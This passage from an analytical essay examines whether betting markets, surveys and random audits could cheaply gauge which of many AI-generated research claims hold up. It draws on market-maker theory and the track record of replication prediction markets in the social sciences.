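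The most the sponsor can lose is also the most that traders can earn between them, which limits what they will spend on research. Suppose rerunning the code would settle a claim for certain, at a cost of $200. A trader who does this when the price is 0.50 can expect to earn at most *b* ln 2, so *b* must be at least 289 for the rerun to be worthwhile. Over 10,000 claims, the sponsor would then pay about $2 million, the same as commissioning every rerun directly. A market saves money only when traders already know something about the claim or can learn it for much less than the cost of a full check. An engineer who recognises a familiar mistake meets this condition, and perhaps a language model that reads the code for a few cents does too.

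Sponsors can also choose where in the price range to spend the subsidy. Chen and Pennock proved that, for a fixed maximum loss, no formula can resist small trades better than another at every price. In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) design formulas that lose the same fraction of the value of the fund behind the market per unit of time at every price, and show how to vary the fund's size over time. High prices matter most for safety claims, and the ordinary LMSR rewards sceptics quite well at those prices. With *b* at 100, a trader who finds a fault in a claim priced at 0.98 can bring the price down to 0.50 for $67, and she gains $322 if the claim fails.

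Many AI claims also depend on one another, for example because they use the same dataset. A single market on all 1,024 combinations of answers to ten yes/no questions has a maximum loss of 100 ln 1,024, or $693, at *b* = 100, the same as ten separate markets combined. Traders in the single market could bet that claim B fails if claim A fails, and Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule such a bet leaves the price of A unchanged. But the number of combinations doubles with every added claim, so computing prices for one market on all 10,000 claims would need drastic shortcuts.

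### When the price reflects everything traders know

Each trader usually knows only part of what matters. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proved that if a contract is "separable", trading brings its price to where it would be if everyone had shared their information. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader would gain by changing only their own. A contract is not separable if, for some set of starting probabilities, all the traders value it at the same figure whatever they have privately learned, even though their combined information would give a different value.

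Suppose a programmer knows whether the code behind a claim is correct, and a statistician knows whether the data are. The code and the data each have a 0.50 probability of being correct. The claim passes only if both are correct, so the price opens at 0.25. If the code is wrong, the programmer sells until the price is close to zero. If it is right, she buys until the price is 0.50. The two do not talk to each other, but the statistician infers from the rise in price that the code is correct. He then moves the price towards 1 if the data are correct, or towards 0 if they are not.

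Suppose instead that the possible faults are a reversed sign in the code and reversed labels in the data, and that the two cancel out. The claim passes if both faults are present or neither is. A programmer who finds the reversed sign still puts the chance at 0.50, because the claim would then pass only if the labels are reversed too. The statistician, who knows only about the labels, also puts it at 0.50. The price stays at 0.50 although the two of them together know the answer. Ostrovsky illustrates the condition with a two-trader example of the same structure.

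This failure requires a coincidence in the probabilities. If labels were reversed only 10% of the time, the programmer's discovery would cut her estimate to 0.10 and trading would resume. But Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that small changes in what traders privately know can also make a separable contract fail. They show that if traders can buy more information in every period, nearly all contracts pool information properly once that information is cheap enough. Access to the code and data behind an AI claim can help the market pool what traders know by making it cheaper for them to investigate.

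Ostrovsky's traders agree on the starting probabilities, draw the right conclusions from one another's trades, never run out of money and don't mind risk. Real traders do mind risk, and this can make them stop buying before the price reaches their own estimate. Suppose a trader believes that a claim priced at 0.50 has a chance of 0.80, and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, a standard way to model caution. If she has $1,000 and *b* is 100, she stops buying at about 0.78. If she has only $100, she stops at about 0.66, although she could afford to push the price to 0.80. Someone reading the price would then underestimate her confidence considerably.

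Small budgets have a similar effect. In the market on 41 experiments, each trader received 100 tokens, worth $50. Moving one price from 0.50 to 0.80 would have taken 92 tokens, while spreading all 100 evenly across the 41 contracts would have moved each price only to about 0.51. A lone expert therefore had to choose between correcting one price and moving several slightly. The organisers could rely on having many traders, with 162 in total and an average of 65 per contract, but a market on 10,000 AI claims will not have 65 human experts for each claim.

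Traders may also dislike betting because they are unsure of the odds. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that with such traders, a market in separable contracts can fail to pool information, and the final price can depend on the opening price the sponsor set. Their experiments with prediction markets matched these results. This problem seems likely to be common in AI research, where a trader may have no record of similar claims to go by.

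Laboratory markets give some idea of how much information gets lost. Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, had groups of six or seven people, mostly students, trade on the order in which three imaginary genes activate one another. An LMSR market maker set prices for the six possible orders, and the organisers released error-prone test results over seven rounds. When each result went privately to one trader, three of the six markets failed to pool the information. Their prices were worse than the plain average of what well-informed individuals would have believed, and some were near 10% for the correct order when the evidence supported about 90%.

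Publishing each result halfway through the round made prices as accurate as they were when every trader saw all the results from the start, and traders who received results early still profited from them. So if traders rerun an AI system's code, a sponsor might let them bet before requiring them to publish what they found.

Other experiments have also found that prices leave out private information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that Page and Siemroth examined 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. The paper's own experiment puts AI traders in the same position.

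### Surveys, weights and group discussion

The simplest alternative to a market is a survey, in which the sponsor asks several people for a probability and averages their answers. Respondents don't need a budget or have to learn how to trade, and their answers count equally. Equal weighting prevents one rich and reckless person from skewing the average, but it also gives someone who has read the code no more influence than someone who hasn't.

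Averaging also ignores whether reviewers are relying on the same evidence. Suppose half of all claims in a field pass, and two reviewers each put the chance for a particular claim at 0.70. If they noticed the same things in the same paper, 0.70 is the right combined figure. If each has separate evidence, the combined figure should be higher. Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84, but the average is still 0.70. According to Hanson, the problem is that people can't tell from a probability alone what information it is based on, whereas traders can partly work this out by watching one another's bets.

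An extremised average corrects for this by pushing the figure away from 0.50. One common formula replaces an average of *p* with *p*ᵏ/[*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ], where *k* is greater than 1. With *k* = 2, the two reviewers' 0.70 becomes 0.84. The sponsor has to estimate *k* from earlier claims whose results are known, and the right value depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For two copies of one language model reading the same paper, *k* should be close to 1.

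Weighted averages count some forecasters' predictions more than others'. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), by the founder of two play-money markets, describes how the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, set its weights. They depended on each person's track record, how recent the forecast was and how often the person updated it, among other things. A market also gives more weight to traders who have been right before, because they have more to bet with. Both methods need enough settled questions to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones.

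Structured deliberation lets people exchange reasons as well as numbers. In the IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), group members first study a claim and each give a private estimate. They then see the others' estimates, discuss them, and each give a second private estimate, which the organisers combine by formula. *repliCATS-SCORE* documents how one project in the SCORE programme used this method on 4,000 published claims. Its data include both rounds of estimates, the participants' written reasons, and group scores from 38 ways of combining the estimates. A sponsor should choose one formula before seeing the replication results, because at least one of the 38 could easily look good by luck.

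The written reasons supply information that a price leaves out, but collecting them takes a lot of labour. If five people each spent half an hour on each of 10,000 claims, they would need 25,000 hours in total.

Sponsors can combine these methods, and they can also pay for survey answers. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, one team ran structured deliberation while another independently ran surveys and markets on the same claims. The surveys came in batches of ten, with prizes of $80, $40, $20 and $20 for the top four forecasters in each batch. Prizes like these attract participants cheaply, but they are not proper scoring rules. A forecaster with an average chance of winning may do better by exaggerating, because everyone ranked below fourth wins nothing.

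### Real money and play money

Servan-Schreiber argues that bettors don't need to risk their own money. In 2003 he ran NewsFutures, a play-money market that gave modest cash prizes to its best performers. He and the economist Justin Wolfers compared it with TradeSports, a real-money market, over a season of more than 200 American football games. They entered both markets in a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters, and NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth.

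That is close to a tie, which is decent evidence that real stakes added little to forecasts of football games. His later comparison covers four political surprises of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election. Hypermind, a play-money market he launched in 2014, was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, which both use real money. But four events is a very small sample, and he was judging his own company's market.

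Play money might even do better than real money, and there is a plausible explanation. When everyone starts with the same number of points, a trader can gain influence only by being right repeatedly. In a real-money market, a rich newcomer can move the price on the first day.

The replication markets have mostly mixed play money with real money. In the four projects that *Predicting replicability* analyses, the organisers gave traders tokens, paid one token for each contract on a finding that replicated, and exchanged tokens for money at the end. Traders could therefore win real money without risking their own.

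Points may be enough to get people to reveal what they already think, but they are less likely to get them to do tedious work. SciCast, a science and technology market with an LMSR market maker, had more than 10,000 users, who played mainly for points. George Mason University (2015) reported only about 200 forecasts a day on some 800 questions, or one forecast per question every four days. Small payments for activity rather than accuracy produced dramatic spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

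Football fans come to a betting market informed because they follow the teams anyway, but hardly anyone reruns an AI system's experiments out of interest. A trader who has to spend $20 on computing to check a claim needs to expect at least $20 back. This is also true when the trader is an AI system, because its operator must pay for the computing in real money.

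## How well human bettors have predicted replications

Since 2012, researchers have run betting markets on a little over 200 findings that other teams then tried to replicate. Nearly all of the findings came from psychology, economics and neighbouring fields. The traders were mostly academics who had little information beyond the papers and the replication plans. The results are the best available evidence on whether bettors can tell sound claims from unsound ones.

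Judging bettors' accuracy requires knowing what a forecaster could score without reading the papers. Tyner and colleagues tested papers in the SCORE programme, and 49% replicated. A forecaster who gave every paper a 49% chance would get a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.5. Knowing each paper's discipline would help little. Replication rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%. Even if half of all papers came from the discipline with the lowest rate and half from the one with the highest, predicting each discipline's own rate would only improve the Brier score to 0.239.

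### The first four projects

In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the first four projects, which all worked in much the same way. The organisers recruited researchers through mailing lists, blogs and Twitter, and gave each one tokens worth $50 ($100 in the first project). Traders saw the original paper, the replication plan and the replication's statistical power. They first completed a survey estimating the probability that each finding would replicate, then traded for 10 days to two weeks with an LMSR market maker.

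In the table, a forecast is correct if it was at least 0.50 for a finding that replicated or below 0.50 for one that did not. The last column gives the score for always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever scored higher for that project.

| Project | Findings | Traders | Replicated | Average price | Markets right | Surveys right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
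| Dreber and colleagues (2015), psychology | 40 | 47, then 45 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016), economics | 18 | 97 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018), social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 92 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| Forsell and colleagues (2019), psychology | 24 | 78 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% | 54% |

Forecasts of whether studies will replicate have varied widely in accuracy. In economics, the 97 traders were only as accurate as someone predicting that all 18 studies would replicate. In the first psychology project, run in two batches in 2012 and 2014, the survey was less accurate than predicting that every study would fail to replicate. The markets on *Nature* and *Science* papers correctly predicted 18 of 21 outcomes.

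Across all 103 findings, the markets got 75 right (73%) and the surveys 68 (66%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and survey averages 0.56. Gordon (2019) gives the markets' Brier score as 0.192, which is 23% lower than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always giving a 50% chance. The markets ranked the findings better than you might expect from that score, since the published rank correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83.

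Traders were too optimistic. About 49% of the findings replicated, but prices averaged 0.63 and survey answers 0.61, which is 14 and 12 points too high. As a result, low prices were more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings with prices below 0.50, only three replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed to replicate. High prices, where these markets were weakest, are the ones that matter to a company deciding whether to rely on a claim.

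Some of the optimism may be the fault of the replications. In the first two projects they had about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original, and so a good deal less for the smaller effects that replications usually find. Camerer and colleagues (2018) used samples with 90% power to detect half the original effect, and their average price was almost exactly right. But Forsell and colleagues also had very large samples, and their prices were 19 points too high. (Their criterion was stricter, with a p-value below 0.0001.)

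A constant bias is easy to remove. Subtracting 14 points from every price would have lowered the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.172. But a sponsor only learns the size of the bias by checking claims, and that size differed from project to project.

### Markets since then

The 2021 market on 41 online experiments tested whether prices could be used to choose which findings to replicate. According to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, the organisers replicated the 12 findings with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random from the rest. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), as did four of the bottom 12 (33%). Their average prices had been close to these rates, at 0.87 and 0.30. Across all 26 findings, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.51. That is a little disappointing, because the team had expected about 0.67,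 and leaving out most of the findings with middling prices should make the correlation stronger.

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers replications of classic studies in social psychology and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran most of the replications. The organisers gave each trader $50 and held two two-week rounds of trading, with 64 traders on 12 studies in December 2019 and 50 traders on 16 studies in September 2020. Sixteen of the 28 studies (57%) replicated. The predicted rate was 70% in the markets and 65% in the survey.

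Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. The survey's correlation was 0.26, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.58, so it may have had no predictive value. Both methods got 18 of 28 right, two more than answering "yes" every time. The market's correlation was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, but with so few studies the difference could be due to chance. Eight of the contracts were harder than usual because they required a given number of results to replicate rather than just one.

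Two projects went beyond established, published findings, and they are the most relevant to AI research. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* covers 100 claims from papers that had not yet passed peer review, in a field only months old. Of the 29 claims that received a well-powered replication, 19 held up. The final market prices correctly predicted 20 of the 29 outcomes, the survey 21, and the opening prices, which the organisers had set from the original p-values, 22. Trading therefore did not improve the forecasts and may have made them slightly worse.

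In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) had 39 traders bet for two weeks on 22 hypotheses about what motivates groups to innovate, which another team was about to test in an online game. The tests supported only six. Prices opened at 0.50 and ended at an average of 0.58, so on average the traders moved them in the wrong direction. They were right about 11 of the 22. The published prices give a Brier score of 0.275, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time and much worse than the 0.198 from predicting the true rate, six in 22, every time.

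The same prices give an AUC of 0.70, though, so the traders seem to have ranked the hypotheses better than chance even though they badly overestimated how many would succeed. With only 22 hypotheses, luck could also explain that result. The prices might have helped a laboratory that used them only to decide what to test first, but they would have misled anyone who treated them as probabilities.

### Three thousand claims, 37 answers

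SCORE's two teams of human forecasters worked on a much larger scale. Replication Markets combined surveys with betting, and repliCATS used the IDEA protocol for group discussion. Each assessed claims from 3,000 published papers. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared the forecasts with 37 independent replications:

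| | Median AUC (range) | Median share right (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The ranges apparently arise because each team had several ways of turning its participants' answers into one forecast per claim. The Center for Open Science announced higher success rates, 76% and 78%, which it described as those of the "best performing metric". They match the tops of the two ranges. (The announcement names repliCATS first, which would give it the 76%, but according to Mody and colleagues the 78% belongs to repliCATS.)

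The medians are the better guide, since the best of many formulas may have come out ahead by luck. The difference between 68% and 78% is also only four of the 37 claims (25 versus 29).

Even the medians are uncertain. Getting 27 of 37 right is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 85%. If roughly half of the 37 claims replicated, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.76 runs from about 0.60 to 0.92. To see what that means in practice, take again the laboratory that can test 50 of 1,000 leads, of which 100 are sound. Choosing by lot, it finds five sound ones. With an AUC of 0.76 it would find about 20, which would be an excellent return on a market. At 0.60 it would find about nine, and at 0.92 about 39. (These figures assume that the forecasts for sound and unsound leads follow bell curves of equal width.)

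The replications were not a random sample of the 3,000 papers. Tyner and colleagues explain that SCORE's teams could attempt only replications that were feasible and that somebody was willing to do. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications. Forecasts may be more or less accurate for claims that are hard to test, and we can't tell which from SCORE's results.

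Even so, the result is encouraging for markets with few trades. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports that 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims in the first round. That is fewer than six trades per claim, compared with an average of 76 in the first four projects, yet the AUC was respectable. A sponsor with thousands of AI claims would also have few trades per claim.

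### What trading adds to a survey

The organisers usually surveyed the traders before opening the market, so they could compare surveys with markets using the same people. The two methods produced similar forecasts, with correlations between final prices and survey averages ranging from 0.74 to 0.95 across the first four projects, the 2021 market and the 28 classic studies.

Markets have usually been slightly more accurate than surveys. The 2021 market had a Brier score of 0.188, against 0.202 for the survey (lower is better). For the classic studies, the scores were 0.22 and 0.24. In the pooled data, the markets scored 0.192, and the published averages and correlations imply about 0.206 for the survey. The market had no advantage on the COVID-19 claims.

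Most of this gap seems to come from how bold the forecasts are. Averaging many people's survey answers pulls the forecast towards the middle, while market prices are more spread out. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a vote for or against replication and used the share of "yes" votes as the forecast, the survey's average error fell from 0.42 to 0.39, close to the market's 0.38. Recalibration has a similar effect. Shifting and stretching both sets of forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible gives Brier scores of about 0.165 for the market and 0.170 for the survey. A sponsor with enough past results to recalibrate a survey this way would gain very little by adding a market.

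The comparison between surveys and markets may favour surveys for two reasons. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that in all of these projects the survey came just before a market, which may have improved the answers, and they suggest randomising the order. The more important reason is that everyone had the same papers and replication plans, and nobody could easily find out anything the others did not know. In theory, a market's main advantage is that it rewards people for finding information that others lack and betting heavily on it, but the replication markets have barely tested this.

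In the pooled data, 65% of the total reduction in error came within the first hour of trading, presumably because traders had already formed their opinions in the survey. It took almost a week to reach 90%, and later trades mostly added noise. In the market on 22 new hypotheses, averaging prices over the second half of the trading period raised their rank correlation with the outcomes from 0.31 to 0.48, though smoothing prices made no significant difference in the pooled data. If AI claims resemble the findings in these markets, a sponsor could close most markets after a few days.

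Deliberation did about as well as betting in SCORE, where both had a median AUC of 0.76. On the COVID-19 preprints, the groups' forecasts correlated less closely with the outcomes (0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for undergraduates) than market prices did (0.41), although 29 claims are too few to be sure of the difference. Deliberation also takes far more of people's time than a survey does.

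Results from human forecasters suggest that a cheap survey, using either a vote count or recalibrated averages, would suit 10,000 ordinary claims better than a market. The case for a market is stronger when some people can learn things that others can't.

### What the forecasts are based on

The p-value in the original paper predicts replication about as well as the markets did. Among the 103 pooled findings, 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who predicted that only the findings at or below 0.005 would replicate would have been right about 75 of the 103, as many as the markets. Assigning the two groups probabilities of 0.74 and 0.28 would have given a Brier score of about 0.198, against the markets' 0.192 (lower is better). That score is somewhat flattering because the two percentages were calculated from the same findings, but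 Gordon and colleagues took the 0.005 threshold from an earlier proposal for a stricter standard of statistical significance.

Traders could see the p-values, so prices should have reflected them and anything else the traders knew, but this other knowledge seems to have added little. The 2021 market is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.51 for prices and 0.40 (ignoring the sign) for the original p-values.

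Sample size matters for a related reason. A study with 50 participants can only reach a p-value below 0.05 if it finds a correlation of at least 0.28. The median correlation in SCORE's replications was 0.10. If the true correlation is that low, any significant result from such a small study is at least 2.8 times too large, so a reader who sees the sample size has good reason to doubt the result.

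A finding's plausibility also helps predict whether it will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Accuracy was 59% among those who read only a short description of each finding and 67% among those who also learned how strong the original evidence was.

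Expertise had little apparent effect on accuracy. On the COVID-19 claims, undergraduates did about as well as a group of mostly graduate students and researchers, and neither statistical knowledge nor experience with research on research reliably predicted accuracy. In the 2021 market, forecasts were no better for studies the traders said they knew more about. Viganola and colleagues also found no link between expertise and accuracy.

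Some groups have done much better. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues had five groups of five people with relevant expertise discuss whether 25 claims would replicate, and the groups were right about 84% of the claims. The more accurate participants considered a wider range of reasons and more often mentioned effect size and reputation, such as that of the research field. But 21 right out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy rate as low as 65%, and groups using the same protocol were right about 68% of SCORE's 37 replications.

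Human forecasters seem to rely mainly on a few cues that almost anyone can spot in a paper. Those cues were informative because of how people in these fields did research at the time, and they may not mean the same thing in a paper by an AI system.

### Would it work for AI-generated claims?

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 to extend replication markets to AI and machine learning. Traders would bet on whether a result holds up when someone reruns the original code, tries the method on other data, or tests the main claim with new code and new data. Organisers would then check only some of the claims. The team also suggested that conferences could use the forecasts to screen submissions. One large AI conference had received more than 8,800 that year. Nobody seems to have run such a market at scale, so it is still unclear how far the record of human bettors applies to AI research.

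The most predictable problem is misjudging the base rate. In the eight projects above that report an average price, that price was between 0.56 and 0.75, while the true success rate ranged from 27% to 66%. Traders seem to start by assuming that somewhat more than half of all claims are right. If only 10% of an AI system's claims hold up and traders still average 0.60, that error alone adds 0.25 to their Brier score, whereas predicting 10% every time would give a total score of 0.09. The prices could still rank claims usefully, as they perhaps did for the 22 new hypotheses, but they would be poor estimates of probability.

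A sponsor can fix this by checking 100 randomly chosen claims, publishing the success rate, and opening every market at that rate. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points. The estimate will go out of date when developers replace the system, which they do every few months.

The p-value is harder to replace. In published psychology, a very low p-value is informative because studies are slow to run, so few researchers can run hundreds and report the best, but an AI system can. If there is no real effect, 20 independent attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.005, and 200 attempts have a 63% chance. A trader who sees only the final paper can't tell how many attempts there were, so the sponsor would need to publish a log of every run. Many machine-learning papers also report benchmark scores without a p-value. Viganola and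 colleagues suggest that the lack of an original p-value is one reason their traders did so badly.

Bettors also can't judge an AI system's paper by its author's career or its laboratory's reputation for careful work. They can use the system's own record, which could be more useful than a human reputation because it may cover thousands of claims. But the same record applies to every claim the system makes, so it helps bettors set the average price without helping them tell the system's good papers from its bad ones.

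Good writing may also stop being a useful sign of careful research. A human author who makes careless errors in the text may have been careless with the data too, so a reviewer can use the writing to guess at the quality of the data. A language model writes equally fluently whether or not the code behind the paper works. None of the replication projects measured how much forecasters rely on style, so the size of this loss is unknown.

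There is little evidence from other fields, and it is not reassuring. The COVID-19 study cites a survey of cancer biologists about five experiments on mice, none of which replicated. The specialists surveyed, who averaged about 90 papers each, correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect only 30% of the time. Five experiments prove little, but good forecasts in social psychology don't guarantee good forecasts in a laboratory science.

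Betting markets may work better for AI claims than they did for replications. Someone betting on a machine-learning result can often read the code, rerun part of it and find a mistake, while a psychologist betting on a replication can't quickly run the study. Traders may therefore have the private information that the replication markets lacked. Computational claims can also be checked faster, so traders would learn within days whether they had been too optimistic, whereas most traders in the replication projects waited months or years.

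A direct test is affordable. An organiser could draw 200 computational claims at random from the output of several AI systems, survey people about them, let the same people bet on them, and then check all 200. If about half held up, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.76 would be about 0.07 either way, compared with 0.16 for SCORE's 37 replications. If only 20 held up, the margin would be about 0.13.

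## Paying bettors when only a few claims are checked

A sponsor with 10,000 AI claims and enough money to test 200 can still let people bet on all of them. When trading closes, the sponsor tests 200 claims chosen at random, settles the bets on those and cancels the rest. This is a random audit, in which each claim has the same known chance of being tested, here 2%. Since any claim could be drawn, traders have some reason to get every price right, and the 200 results are a fair sample of all 10,000.

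### How Replication Markets paid its traders

The largest trial of this idea is Replication Markets, the betting project in the SCORE programme. According to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), an independent team would pick about 200 of the 3,000 claims at random for testing, and traders could win more than $100,000 in total prizes. As Gordon (2021) describes in *Estimating credibility of science claims*, trading ran in monthly rounds of about 300 claims, and each trader got 300 points per round. A "yes" contract paid one point if a replication succeeded, a "no" contract paid one point if it failed, and neither paid anything if nobody attempted one. The team expected about 100 direct replications, or 3.3% of the claims.

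A "yes" contract on a claim with an 80% chance of replicating might cost 0.50 points, but it returned less than 0.03 points on average because few claims were tested. Traders still bought these contracts because unspent points expired at the end of the round. They could only compare claims with each other, and if every claim had the same chance of being tested, that chance didn't affect the comparison. Prices could therefore still reflect the chance that a claim would replicate if tested.

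To turn points into money, the project set aside $900 for each claim that a replication would settle. It expected ten such claims per round, which made a pool of $9,000 for traders to share in proportion to the points they earned. That was $30 for each of the 300 claims in a round, and about $41 for each of the 218 people who traded in the first round. A fixed pool limits what the sponsor spends, but it also makes the value of a point depend on how many points everyone else wins.

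A trader with 300 points could move the price of only two of the 300 claims from 0.50 to 0.80, because each move cost 132 points. The project's version of the LMSR used powers of 2, which made prices harder to move than in the version described earlier.

The first round opened in September 2019, and the project paid its prizes about two years later. According to *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021), it paid $142,000 on 121 questions, including 12 about overall replication rates and 30 about COVID-19 papers. The other 79 questions covered 2.6% of the 3,000 ordinary claims, even though the team had widened its rules partway through to count tests on existing datasets.

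### Scaling up the payouts

Someone who risks her own money, or spends it on research, has to consider the odds of a check, unlike a trader with free points that expire. In the earlier example, a trader rightly believes that a claim priced at 0.50 has a 0.80 chance of passing, and *b* = 100. If a check is certain, she gains $19.3 on average by moving the price to 0.80. If the sponsor checks 2% of claims and refunds all other bets, her average gain is 2% of that, or $0.39. Research that costs $5 is well worth doing when a check is certain, but with a 2% chance of a check it loses her $4.61 on average, so she won't do it and the price will stay at 0.50.

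If a claim has a 2% chance of being checked, the sponsor can restore the bettor's average gain by multiplying payouts by 1/0.02 = 50. The sponsor can keep the refunds for unchecked claims and multiply both the bettor's gain and her loss by 50 when a check takes place. Alternatively, the sponsor can charge her the ordinary price, give no refund if there is no check, and pay $50 instead of $1 for each winning contract.

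| | Passes a check (1.6%) | Fails a check (0.4%) | No check (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, ordinary payouts | +$47.0 | −$91.6 | $0 | +$0.39 |
| Refunds, gains and losses × 50 | +$2,350 | −$4,581 | $0 | +$19.3 |
| No refunds, payouts × 50 | +$6,840 | −$91.6 | −$91.6 | +$19.3 |

With refunds, a bettor could lose about $4,580 on a single claim, and the sponsor will want a deposit of that size to guarantee she can pay. Lowering *b* doesn't help, because it shrinks her average gain by the same proportion as the deposit. At a 2% check rate, she has to risk $238 for every dollar she expects to gain, compared with less than $5 when a check is certain. She also loses the interest on her deposit. At 5%, that is $229 over a year, twelve times what she expects to make from the bet. The sponsor can avoid most of this cost by drawing the claims to check as soon as trading closes and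 returning the deposits on the other 98% the same day. The average cost of a year's wait for the check then falls to about $4.60 per claim.

Without refunds, the trader risks at most $91.60 for a chance at a large payout, but she loses her stake more than 98% of the time. The risk of a large loss shifts to the sponsor, which no longer has a low cap on what it can lose on any one claim. If traders push a price from 0.50 to 0.99, the sponsor collects $391 and will owe almost $23,000 if that claim is drawn for checking and passes. A sponsor with thousands of claims can absorb such a loss more easily than a trader could, because it also keeps the stakes on the claims it never checks.

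Neither arrangement does much for a cautious trader with little money. The Kelly rule, which project member Charles Twardy explained to Replication Markets traders (writing as ctwardy, in *Replication*), picks the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest over many bets. The rule leads to the same bets as the logarithmic caution described earlier, so a trader with $1,000 stops buying at about 0.78 when a check is certain. With a 2% chance of a check and payouts scaled up by 50, she stops at 0.55 if the sponsor gives refunds and at 0.53 if it does not. Adjusted for risk, the bet is worth about $3.25 to her with refunds and $1.40 without them, so the research is still not worth its $5 cost. Twardy warns that even the Kelly rule is too aggressive for most people to be comfortable with.

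Pooling many bets solves this problem. A fund that found 1,000 such mispriced claims could expect 20 checks and a total gain of about $19,300, with roughly a 7% chance of losing money overall before research costs. If the sponsor promised to draw exactly 20 of those 1,000 claims, the fund could lose at most $91,600 under the refund scheme, so it would need to deposit only that amount instead of the $4.6 million required for separate deposits on each claim. The 7% figure assumes that claims fail independently. A fund that bought 200 claims resting on the same faulty dataset would be much more likely to lose money. Few people could study 1,000 claims carefully, so pooling suits firms and AI traders better than individual scientists.

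Random audits save money on checks but not on the betting subsidy. If a check costs $200, testing 200 claims costs $40,000, compared with $2 million for all 10,000. But with scaled payouts, the average subsidy in the earlier example is still about $193,000, the same as if the sponsor checked every claim. Most of that money goes to the few people who bet on the randomly selected claims.

### When the price decides which claims to test

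Choosing claims at random wastes some checks on claims that nobody doubts or cares about, so a sponsor will want to use prices to choose which ones to check. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* mentions that a sponsor could test the findings with the lowest prices, to catch false ones, or those with prices near 0.50, where a test would be most informative. But if prices determine which claims the sponsor tests, traders have a reason to bet on which claims will be tested as well as on which are true.

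A sponsor might test every claim priced at 0.80 or above, because people will rely on those, and refund all bets on the rest. Suppose a trader finds a serious bug in a claim priced at 0.90 and now thinks its chance of passing is only 0.10. If she sells until the price is 0.10, the sponsor won't test the claim and she earns nothing. If she stops at 0.81, the test goes ahead and she gains $56.7 on average. Nobody else who knows about the bug has a reason to push the price any lower, so readers will see a price of 0.81 and assume the claim is probably sound.

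A trader may even have a reason to move a price she thinks is right, as Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. In their example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers has the higher market price for finishing a project on time. The prices are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert thinks that A's true chance is 70% and that B's price is right. If she corrects only A's price, the manager hires B and her bet on A is void. So she also pushes B's price below 70%, which leads the manager to hire A, the worse developer. She expects to profit from her bet on A, and she loses no money on her false forecast about B because that bet is now void.

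Markets of this kind, in which the forecasts help determine what happens, are called decision markets. Chen and colleagues credit Hanson with the original proposal, which cancelled bets on the options not chosen. Othman and Sandholm later proved that no scoring rule can keep traders honest in every trade in such a market if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

The sponsor can solve this by choosing partly at random which claims to test. Let *d* be the chance that it tests a particular claim, given the final prices, and let *S* be what a trader would gain or lose on that claim in an ordinary market. The sponsor pays her *S*/*d* if it tests the claim and nothing if it does not. On average she receives *d* × *S*/*d* = *S*, which doesn't depend on *d*, so she can't gain by changing the chance of a test. This is the same method as multiplying by 50, except that the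 multiplier, 1/*d*, can now differ between claims.

Chen and colleagues also proved that every option must have some chance of selection. Suppose two traders agree about everything except one claim that the sponsor will certainly not test. One thinks the probability that it is true is 0.20, and the other thinks it is 0.90. Because the claim won't be tested, both expect the same average payment from any given report. No payment rule can therefore make 0.20 the uniquely best report for one trader and 0.90 for the other.

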